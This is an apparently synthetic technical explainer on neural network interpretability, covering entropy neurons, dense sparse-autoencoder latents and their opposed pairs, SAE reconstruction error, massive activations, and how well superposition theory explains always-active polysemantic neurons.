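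The neurons also regulate only token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this from how a model computes the confidence it states in words.

The evidence fits several partly independent mechanisms better than one general system. Neuron 11.2870 responds to the start of a repeat, 11.2378 becomes more active as a repeat continues, and 23.417 can change confidence in either direction. Rare tokens may involve another group. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that final-layer neurons with a strong influence on rare tokens work together but are spread across the layer.

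An entropy neuron can thus affect every token's probability without being active on every input, whereas most of the toy network's leftover neurons seem to stay active regardless of which features are present. A general calibration system would need neurons that respond to overconfidence across unrelated kinds of text. Researchers could look for them by grouping predictions with the same confidence and checking whether a neuron is more active in the kinds of text where those predictions are more often wrong.

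## Always-active units that remain after a sparse decomposition

When researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's residual stream into simpler units, most of the units are active rarely and have a recognisable meaning, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and are hard to describe. All of these units are directions that the autoencoder, a separately trained network, finds in the language model's activations, not neurons of the language model itself. The frequently active units still raise the same question as leftover polysemantic neurons, which is whether they are by-products of training or reflect something the model needs.

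### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a vector x from the language model into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f are the SAE's latents. A latent's encoder weights, one row of W_enc, determine when it is active. When active, it adds its decoder vector, one column of W_dec, to the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most latents at zero. Two common designs for this are the TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents, and the JumpReLU SAE, which sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The JumpReLU SAE's training loss also includes a penalty for each active latent.

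Suppose the activation x has two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with the directions of the triangle from earlier: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For x = (2, 0.3), the three weighted sums are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first latent is active, and the reconstruction is (2, 0). The error, (0, 0.3), is the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct.

The SAEs discussed below are much larger. One for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers, has 16,384 latents. The language model never computes these latents, and training an SAE on it doesn't change how it works.

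### Removing the dense directions and training again

A dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training alone creates these latents. They removed the subspace spanned by an existing SAE's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's last-layer activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents.

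The SAE trained without the dense directions developed almost no dense latents, while the one trained without the sparse directions still had many. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training method produced some dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared after the researchers removed the dense directions. The number of dense latents also levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so they are not a sign of unfinished training.

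This is good evidence that the residual stream contains signals present on a large share of tokens, but it does not show that the language model uses them or that each dense latent matches one signal. An earlier version of the work, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

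A dense latent can mix unrelated quantities even when there is no shortage of dimensions. Suppose two quantities, u and v, lie along perpendicular directions. If both are rare, one latent for each is the sparser choice, because a token with only u needs one active latent. With latents for u + v and u − v, the same token would need two. But if u and v are both present on every token, either choice needs two active latents, so training for sparsity doesn't favor the original quantities over the combinations.

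### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with

s_i = max_{j≠i} [cos(enc_i, enc_j) × cos(dec_i, dec_j)],

where enc and dec are a latent's encoder weights and decoder vector. If two latents have cosines of −0.98 and −0.97, the score is 0.95. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The researchers found the same tendency in GPT-2 and in both kinds of SAE.

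The likely reason is that a latent cannot be negative. A quantity that is sometimes 3 and sometimes −2 needs one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. Both latents represent the same quantity, so counting them as two features would be a mistake.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives the pairs of latents for an idealised SAE that encodes one number and is trained with a penalty proportional to the size of its activations. The best bias is then close to the median of the data. Suppose a quantity is 0 on 30% of tokens, 1 on 40% and 2 on 30%. With a bias of 0, one latent can encode every value, and its average activation is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1. With a bias of 1, one latent encodes values above 1 and another encodes values below 1, and their average activations add up to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

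One latent is enough if the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, because the median is then that lowest value. Otherwise the best solution has two latents, each active at most half of the time. This fits the observed range of 10% to 50%, although the Gemma SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead of their size. Dorrell also reports that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative, so the method produces the pairing but not the dense line that the pair represents.

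### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with its own automatic test:

| Class | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation with the distance from a boundary is stronger than 0.4 | early layers; all layers for distance from the start of the text |
| Context binding | over 75% of the changes under steering go the intended way | middle layers |
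| Null space | over 20% of the encoder weights' length lies in directions that the unembedding almost ignores | last layers |
| Initial letter | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter | last layer |
| Part of speech | word class predicts activity with a score above 0.75 | early layers |
| Principal component | cosine with the direction of greatest variation is above 0.75 | across layers |

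Position latents respond to the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Inserting extra line breaks did not change the response of one paragraph latent, so it does not simply count tokens since the last line break. Position signals are useful on every token, for example to predict when a sentence will end.

Initial-letter latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter. One such latent is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. The last layer has 114 such latents, but only 21 are dense. Others cover narrower groups, such as tokens starting with "Br", and are active on less than 1% of tokens.

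The part-of-speech latents mostly distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". Many of them score about 0.8, as a latent would if, for example, 85% of the tokens that activate it were in the first group and 75% of those that do not were in the second. The match may be imperfect partly because narrower latents take over some cases. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post that introduces SAEs with a nested design, argues that narrower latents break up general concepts such as parts of speech in this way in standard SAEs.

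The principal-component class is the least informative. One pair of opposed latents reconstructs most of the activations' first principal component, and it appears regardless of the SAE's size or sparsity. Sun and colleagues could not say what the pair means. Other dense latents do not lie mainly in the top five principal components, so capturing the largest variation does not explain all dense latents.

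### Directions whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject changes from one text to another. In one article, a latent in layer 12 is active on facts about a casino, and its opposite latent is active on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same pair distinguishes healthcare from a press conference.

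Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model writes. They gave the model a text and recorded which passages activated each latent in a pair. The model then continued the text without steering and with steering towards each latent separately. Another language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled. For several pairs, over 75% of the judgements that changed under steering shifted towards the intended latent.

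The judge rated far more continuations unclear when the example passages came from other texts. For the 11 pairs with the best results, it rated 2% to 5% unclear with examples from the same text and 53% to 80% with examples from other texts. For the casino pair, the figures were 4% and 71%.

A context-binding direction would stand for whatever the current text assigns to it, like the letter x in an algebra problem. Its strongest activations across many texts would therefore look polysemantic, even though it has one role. Researchers usually assume instead that a direction has one fixed meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

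The steering test shows that these directions affect what the model writes about, but it is weaker evidence that their meaning changes between texts. A latent that always meant "the main subject rather than the background" would also push a casino article towards casinos, and the result would not resemble passages about healthcare. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily rule out such a general but abstract property. Repeating the comparison with ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the uncertainty comes from switching texts alone.

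### The null-space latents and the model's confidence

Sun and colleagues looked for latents connected to the unembedding's effective null space using a measure, α, that is nearly the same as ρ, the score for entropy neurons. α is the share of the length of a latent's encoder weight vector that lies in the ten directions to which the unembedding is least sensitive. (The paper's printed formula adds the ten components without squaring them, but its text describes a share of the vector's length, which is what ρ measures.) In the last layer, 0.4% of latents had an α of 0.2 or more, and the researchers called these null-space latents. Of these, 75% are dense, and those dense ones make up 40% of all the dense latents in that layer.

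This concentration is striking because dense latents are rare. The 21 dense initial-letter latents are 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the SAE. However, the cut-off is generous, because an α of 0.2 means that only 4% of the squared length lies in the null space. A random vector would have an α of about 0.07.

The researchers learned little about these latents from the passages that activate them. They learned nothing useful from the tokens the latents promote, since most were odd tokens that rarely appeared in training. They therefore tested the latents' effect on the model's confidence. For one latent from each opposed pair with an α above 0.3, they replaced the residual stream's component along that latent's decoder vector with a constant. They compared the resulting change in output entropy with the change for 50 random latents.

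Some null-space latents had a much larger effect than the random ones. Removing the direction of latent 14325 and its partner, 13748, had by far the largest effect. It lowered the output entropy, so this direction normally makes the model less confident. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze RMSNorm's scale. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar reduction for entropy neurons when they froze LayerNorm's divisor. The pair's combined activation also correlates strongly with output entropy.

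That correlation helps explain why the pair is dense and why the passages that activate it seem unrelated, since every prediction has some uncertainty. The signal may come from more than one neuron, because the residual stream at the last layer sums what all earlier layers have added along this direction. Measuring how much each neuron and attention head contributes to the signal would link the latents to specific parts of the model.

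Other null-space latents hardly changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of them may carry signals for attention sinks, the tokens that attention heads attend to when no other token is useful. These results therefore don't show that 40% of the layer's dense latents regulate confidence.

### The dense latents without an explanation

Sun and colleagues say that they explained less than half of the dense latents. The null-space and initial-letter classes could cover up to 60% of the dense latents in the last layer, so the explained share must be lower in some earlier layers. A latent that passes one of the tests is still only partly explained, as the principal-component latents show.

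Some of the unexplained latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, which should break up into recognisable parts in a larger SAE. Others may combine several dense signals. These latents should change with the random starting weights but stay within the same subspace.

Results from other kinds of models are mixed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure and found that almost none of the latents in a high-frequency group had a clear meaning. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a latent is active and how interpretable it is. A few latents in that SAE were active on almost all samples, so the 50% limit from Dorrell's idealised case does not hold for every SAE.

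### What the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

Dense signals may also make up part of the error, x − x̂. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE's training loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent. To represent a signal that is present on every token, the SAE must activate one latent from an opposed pair on every token, which lowers the loss only where the signal's squared size exceeds λ. A weak dense signal can therefore stay in the error even if training works perfectly. Shi and colleagues make the same point about activations that combine sparse features with a dense component. The error can also contain ordinary features. Dorrell shows that an optimal SAE can leave out a feature if the feature varies widely enough while each latent is inactive.

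In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error and tested it on new activations. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A linear prediction of the error's squared length was more accurate, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. The predicted error has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so uniform shrinkage alone does not explain it. The SAEs seem to miss much of the content of some subspaces.

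The researchers call the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. For example, suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and half of that is linear error. If a wider SAE leaves 15% unexplained, we would expect linear error to fall to about 5% of the variance and nonlinear error to stay at about 10%. If this pattern continued at larger widths, adding latents would never remove all of the error.

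The linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE error also behave differently. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A better method for choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

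Some of the linear error consists of features that a general-purpose SAE lacks the capacity to represent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on medical text only. These SAEs had less error than general ones, and less of it was linear. Specialised training therefore recovers some of the missing features, but it does not reveal what the nonlinear error contains. Nobody has shown that it consists of dense signals.

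Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs alongside the sparse latents. This would resemble the direct linear connection proposed earlier as a test for the toy network, whose leftover neurons have a nearly linear combined effect.

### One very large direction

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tried a simple version of such a channel. Many language models have a few extremely large activations, which attract attention to particular tokens. As a result, up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer can lie along one direction, the first principal component.

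When most of the variance lies along one direction, the total variance explained can hide large errors in the other directions. If 99% of the variance lies along the main direction and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, then leaving 0.2% of the total unexplained means missing 20% of the variance in all other directions. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

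How the SAE divides a direction among latents also affects deletion experiments. Suppose the main direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to produce (10, 0). It can use one latent along (1, 0), or two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Deleting the first of these two leaves (5, −3.75), which introduces a false signal of −3.75 in the second coordinate.

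TopK training allows many such combinations, and different training runs find different ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose deletion did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. In four models, removing only the parts of the top latents that lie outside the main direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, so the damage came mostly from breaking the cancellation. A large effect from deleting a latent is therefore not enough to show that the latent represents a feature of the language model.

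The problem is smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where the main direction accounts for 78% of the variance and most of the 50 most important latents recur in other runs. Delisle and Tan found two latents closely aligned with that direction, which fits the opposed pair that Sun and colleagues describe.

One solution is to remove the main direction, train the SAE on the rest, and then add the direction back. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred. The error outside the main direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested, so a single dense direction does not account for most of the missing content.

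### Training dense latents away

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach and changed the training penalty to discourage dense latents. A standard JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. Ten latents that are each active on 5% of tokens cost the same as one that is active on 50%, since both arrangements average 0.5 active latents per token. The new penalty adds a term for the square of each latent's frequency. It is proportional to

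Σ p_i (1 + p_i / p₀),

where p_i is how often latent i is active and p₀ sets where the extra cost becomes important. With p₀ at 10%, the ten sparse latents cost 0.75 and the single dense one costs 3.

The new penalty removed nearly all the dense latents in SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Latents that were active more often tended to be less interpretable, so the researchers also weighted each latent by its frequency when scoring the SAEs. An ordinary average can hide a small group, as with the Sparse Transformer's score, even if the group is often active. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, for instance, at least ten of the 105 or so dense latents are active on an average token. The new penalty tended to improve interpretability by the weighted score, while the ordinary average showed no clear pattern.

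This makes a practical case for the penalty, since someone reading the active latents on a token would find fewer that they can't interpret. It doesn't show that the dense latents were errors. Smith and colleagues say that some may be meaningful, and that the penalty might split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. The penalty encourages such splitting, since in the example above, replacing one latent active 50% of the time with ten active 5% of the time reduces the penalty by three quarters. A reader replying to *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the method, objects that the dense latents could be parts of a larger dense subspace. Splitting them would then raise the interpretability score while making the SAE a less accurate description of the model.

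The retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this objection. The penalty changes the SAE but not the language model, so the model's dense signals must end up in rarer latents or in the SAE's reconstruction error. The direction of latent 14325 would be a good test case. If an SAE trained with the penalty on the same activations still reproduced the model's output entropy, its latents would have to carry that signal in some other form. If the entropy changed, the SAE would have become more interpretable by leaving out something the model uses.

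Google DeepMind has since adopted a frequency penalty in its public SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The penalty prevented dense latents from forming, so researchers who want to study them in those models will have to train their own SAEs without it.

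## How well superposition theory explains the leftover neurons

According to superposition theory, polysemantic neurons save space by storing several rare features together. This explains many neurons in the early layers of language models quite well. It works poorly for the leftover neurons of the toy network and for entropy neurons, which affect every feature or every token at once.

### Rarity and importance

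The triangle of three features in two dimensions comes from a model that Elhage and colleagues define as

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x lists the strengths of the features, W compresses them into a smaller number of dimensions, and x′ is the reconstruction. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises a weighted squared error,

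L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where a larger importance, I_i, makes errors on feature i more costly.

With two features and one dimension, W has three simple options: (1, 0), which ignores feature 2; (0, 1), which ignores feature 1; and (1, −1), which stores both in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues calculate the errors for features that are either 0 or 1 and are present with probability p. Ignoring a feature gives an error of 1 whenever it is present, so the average error is p. With (1, −1), the ReLU recovers either feature perfectly if it appears alone. When both are present, which happens with probability p², they cancel and the network misses both, giving an error of 2. The average error from sharing is therefore 2p², which is less than p if p is below 1/2.

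Importance changes this balance. If feature 1 has an importance of 1, the cheapest options are as follows, with the cost of the next-best option in brackets:

| Importance of feature 2 | Each present 20% of the time | Each present 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ignore feature 2: 0.020 (0.044) | share: 0.003 (0.005) |
| 1 | share: 0.080 (0.200) | share: 0.005 (0.050) |
| 10 | ignore feature 1: 0.200 (0.440) | share: 0.028 (0.050) |

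Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity. They found the same three outcomes, with sharp transitions between them.

This model has no neurons in its compressed layer, because no activation function acts on the individual numbers in h. Rotating all the feature directions together would not change the outputs. To study neurons, the researchers added a ReLU to that layer. In networks with 10 features and five neurons, the neurons were monosemantic when features were common and became polysemantic as features became rarer. At intermediate frequencies, the same network could have both kinds.

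The closest match to a mostly monosemantic layer with leftover polysemantic neurons is a network that computes the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. At intermediate sparsity, many of its neurons represented a single feature, while others were highly polysemantic. The neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons also had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations would seem to respond to one feature and their weaker ones to a mixture, much like the neurons of the SoLU models. Superposition can therefore produce leftover neurons, at least when a layer has fewer neurons than features.

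### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension a network gives to each feature. They call this the feature's capacity:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

W_i is the direction of feature i, including its length. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds the overlap with every other feature. With two features in one dimension, the possibilities include

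| W | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training has to divide a limited total among the features. At the best division, slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if, even with that much, slightly more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this shared amount. It gets no capacity if adding slightly more, starting from zero, would reduce the loss by less.

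Scherlis and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs and whose task is to estimate Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is a feature's importance. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis, k, which is high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally large. A feature gets a fraction of a dimension only if

2λ / (k − 1) < v_i < λ,

where λ depends on how scarce the dimensions are. If a feature always has the same size when present, and is equally often positive and negative, its kurtosis is 1 divided by its frequency. A feature present 5% of the time has a kurtosis of 20, so it shares a dimension if its importance lies between about 0.11λ and λ. At 25%, the range shrinks to between 0.67λ and λ. A feature present at least a third of the time never shares, and gets either a full dimension or none. If this result holds more widely, a signal that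 is present on almost every input should not be in superposition at all.

### Superposition and polysemanticity without each other

Capacity does not determine what individual neurons respond to. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron represents one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Now each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, each feature still has a capacity of 1, and a linear readout can recover both exactly. As Shi and colleagues point out, the neurons are polysemantic even though there is no superposition.

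The reverse occurs in the feature decoder. Its 64 inputs hold 512 features in superposition, but each of its clean neurons responds to one feature.

Neurons can also mix features by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In their toy network, a penalty on the size of activations pushes each feature towards a single neuron, usually the one that responded to it most strongly at the start. Because the starting weights are random, two features sometimes end up on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the negative interference, so the features stay together.

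With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1 in m chance of starting on the same neuron, and half of those pairs have opposite signs, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and four in one with 4,096. The trained networks matched it closely. But each input contained only one feature, so features could share a neuron without raising the loss. If features sometimes appeared together, sharing would raise the loss and training would tend to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues also report that noise in the neurons can cause incidental polysemanticity.

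For the feature decoder's 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the same formula gives 64, which matches the number of leftover neurons almost exactly, but only by coincidence. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, but the leftover group grew from 33 to 130 neurons as the inputs increased from 32 to 128. An accidental pair would also give a neuron only two features, while the leftover neurons each have most of the 512.

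Whether incidental polysemanticity counts as superposition depends on the definition. If superposition means having more features than dimensions, it does not count. Shi and colleagues instead require that feature directions overlap and that the features be recoverable. Two features that share a neuron can meet both conditions even in a layer with enough dimensions to represent each feature separately.

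### Shared neurons in the early layers of language models

Some of the best evidence for superposition in language models comes from word sequences. Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 features in Pythia using only a few neurons at a time. In early layers, they found that recognising a compound such as "social security" required a combination of neurons that each also responded to many unrelated sequences.

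A combination of neurons can be far more specific than any neuron in it. If three neurons each fire independently on 2% of tokens, all three fire together on only eight tokens in a million. A small set of neurons can therefore identify many more sequences than it has neurons.

Word sequences are also well suited to sharing neurons. They far outnumber the neurons, and they seldom interfere with each other because each is rare and only a few can end at the same token. A feature such as "the text is Python code" is present on every token of a long passage, so it would interfere more often with features that shared its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that such broad features seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers, but they could not establish that those neurons were truly monosemantic.

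*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* criticises earlier research on the origins of polysemanticity for not checking whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word. A shared word could not explain the neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", because the two phrases have no word in common.

Gurnee and colleagues also found larger input weights and more negative biases in the first quarter of the MLP layers, which they interpret as a sign of much more superposition there. This evidence is weaker, because the neurons with clearly negative biases in the feature decoder are mostly monosemantic and use those biases to filter out interference already present in the input. A negative bias may therefore show that a neuron has interference to remove without showing that it stores several features.

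In the distilled TinyStories model, where researchers know which clean neurons the smaller layer has to imitate, features that often occurred together tended to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to represent such features at right angles, but place them close together when there are too few dimensions. The features that share a neuron therefore need not be a random selection.

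### Interference in the weights

If two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights connecting those features contain noise as well. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, illustrate this by multiplying W by its transpose, which gives the effective weight from each feature to each output. For the triangle, the result is

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
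|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Output C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A network with enough dimensions would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The six values of −0.5 are interference weights, which connect the features but do not help with the task.

The researchers trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring all the small weights would remove some useful ones and keep some interference weights.

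This matters for counting features, because a neuron that seems to respond weakly to many features may have one useful connection and many accidental ones. The evidence is very preliminary. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their informal note like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and they say they have low confidence in all of its claims.

Noise of this kind can't account for the toy network's leftover neurons, because their combined map passes 64 directions on at almost exactly full strength. Entries of that map that connect one feature to another feature's output are still interference weights in the researchers' sense. The pass-through reading could be tested with a comparison like the one between their two networks, using two feature decoders with the same compression matrix, P, but different starting weights. It predicts that the decoders' leftover neurons would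 compute nearly the same map, even if no neuron in one matched a neuron in the other.

### Neurons that act on everything at once

If a leftover neuron exists to save space, it should respond to a limited set of features that are rare and seldom occur together, and a later part of the network should be able to tell those features apart. The toy network's leftover neurons meet neither condition, since they respond to most features and behave almost linearly.

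Linear neurons cannot separate features in superposition. For two features stored in opposite directions, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each, however rare they are. For 512 equally common features in 64 dimensions, it explains an average of 64/512, or 12.5%. No activation function follows the leftover neurons in the feature decoder, so the other neurons must separate the features.

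The rotation example better explains why the leftover neurons look polysemantic. As long as they all stay active, only their combined linear map affects the output. We could mix their input weights, undo the mixing in their output weights and adjust the biases to keep them active, and the network would give the same answers. Each neuron would then respond to a different set of features than before. The features that activate any one of these neurons are therefore partly arbitrary, and we would learn little about what the neuron does from a list of them.

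Elhage and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their networks. When the task was only to reproduce the features and the hidden neurons had biases, training made all the biases positive, so the neurons acted linearly. Without biases, a network with enough features could imitate this linear behaviour by averaging over the features. They considered this a weakness of the task and switched to computing absolute values, which a network cannot do without its activation functions. The feature decoder needs some nonlinear neurons to separate its features, but it seems to use 65 others in this linear way.

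Entropy neurons are nonlinear, but they do not fit the theory either, because no later neurons exist that could tell several stored features apart.

### Whether a general job is one feature

A defender of superposition theory could reply that a general job is itself a feature, one present on almost every input. An entropy neuron that tracked the risk of a confident error would then be monosemantic, even if the passages that activate it seemed unrelated. A similar defence of context-binding latents would have to treat a role such as "the current subject" as their one feature.

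This reply makes a prediction about entropy neurons. If confidence is an important feature that is present on almost every token, the capacity result implies that it should have its own dimension. GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons write to an effective null space, which fits this prediction. The evidence is only suggestive, because Scherlis and colleagues derived the result for a much simpler network, and dropout may also encourage such directions.

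The reply is less convincing for the toy network. Elhage and colleagues were thinking of features as the properties that have their own neurons in a sufficiently large model. The feature decoder had spare neurons, but it used 65 neurons for a map with 64 independent directions. No single quantity describes what that map passes on, so calling it one feature would make the word too broad.

Counting jobs as features also makes "monosemantic" depend on whether we look at a neuron's inputs or its effects. A neuron that fires only on the word "bank" but promotes both "loan" and "river" has one meaning by its inputs and two by its effects. An entropy neuron may be the reverse, with many input meanings but a single effect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can also depend on whether one accepts a group of related features as a single feature.

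Judging neurons only by their effects would also let almost any neuron pass. Every neuron has one set of output weights, so it always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. In that sense, even the "prime factors" neuron has a single effect.

It is more useful to ask whether later layers have to distinguish between the inputs that activate a neuron. "Prime factors" and a German word fragment call for different continuations, so later layers have to use other neurons to tell them apart. LayerNorm divides by the same number regardless of what activated an entropy neuron, so the network doesn't have to tell those inputs apart. This criterion separates neurons that store several features from neurons with a general job, without deciding whether the job counts as a feature. Researchers could apply it by testing whether a neuron's effect depends on the other neurons that fire with it. They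 would replace the other neurons' activations on one input with those from an unrelated input that activates the neuron equally strongly. Swapping only the neuron's own activation would change nothing, because the two values are equal.

### What interference still explains

Superposition does explain why the toy network can't be sure whether a weak reading is real. Choosing a better compression matrix would hardly help. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the overlap between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

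Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ d(d − m) / m.

For the feature decoder, the limit is 512 × 448 / 64 = 3,584, or an average squared overlap of 0.0137 per pair, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Even the best arrangement would therefore reduce typical interference only from about 0.20 to 0.19.

How superposition theory explains the leftover neurons depends on which reading of them is correct. On the confidence-tilt reading, they exist because of interference, since they correct the outputs for weak signals that might be real. On the pass-through reading, interference explains the clean neurons instead, because superposition in the input makes a linear map insufficient. If the input had 512 dimensions and every feature were at right angles to the others, a linear map could recover all the features, and neurons like the leftover ones would be enough.

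The theory also allows for neurons that clean up interference. Elhage and colleagues found an example in one of their absolute-value networks, where one neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −0.5 for feature B, and output weights of 0.5 and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but also a false 4 to B's. A second neuron then strongly reduces B's output, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. The second neuron is useful mainly because the first one mixes two features. On the pass-through reading, the feature decoder's clean neurons similarly cancel the errors that the leftover neurons introduce.

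Entropy neurons deal with uncertainty that would remain even without interference. A model with a separate dimension for every feature still could not reliably predict which name will follow "Mr." in a new text, and it could still assign too much probability to one name. Neurons that regulate confidence would therefore still be useful in a language model without superposition.
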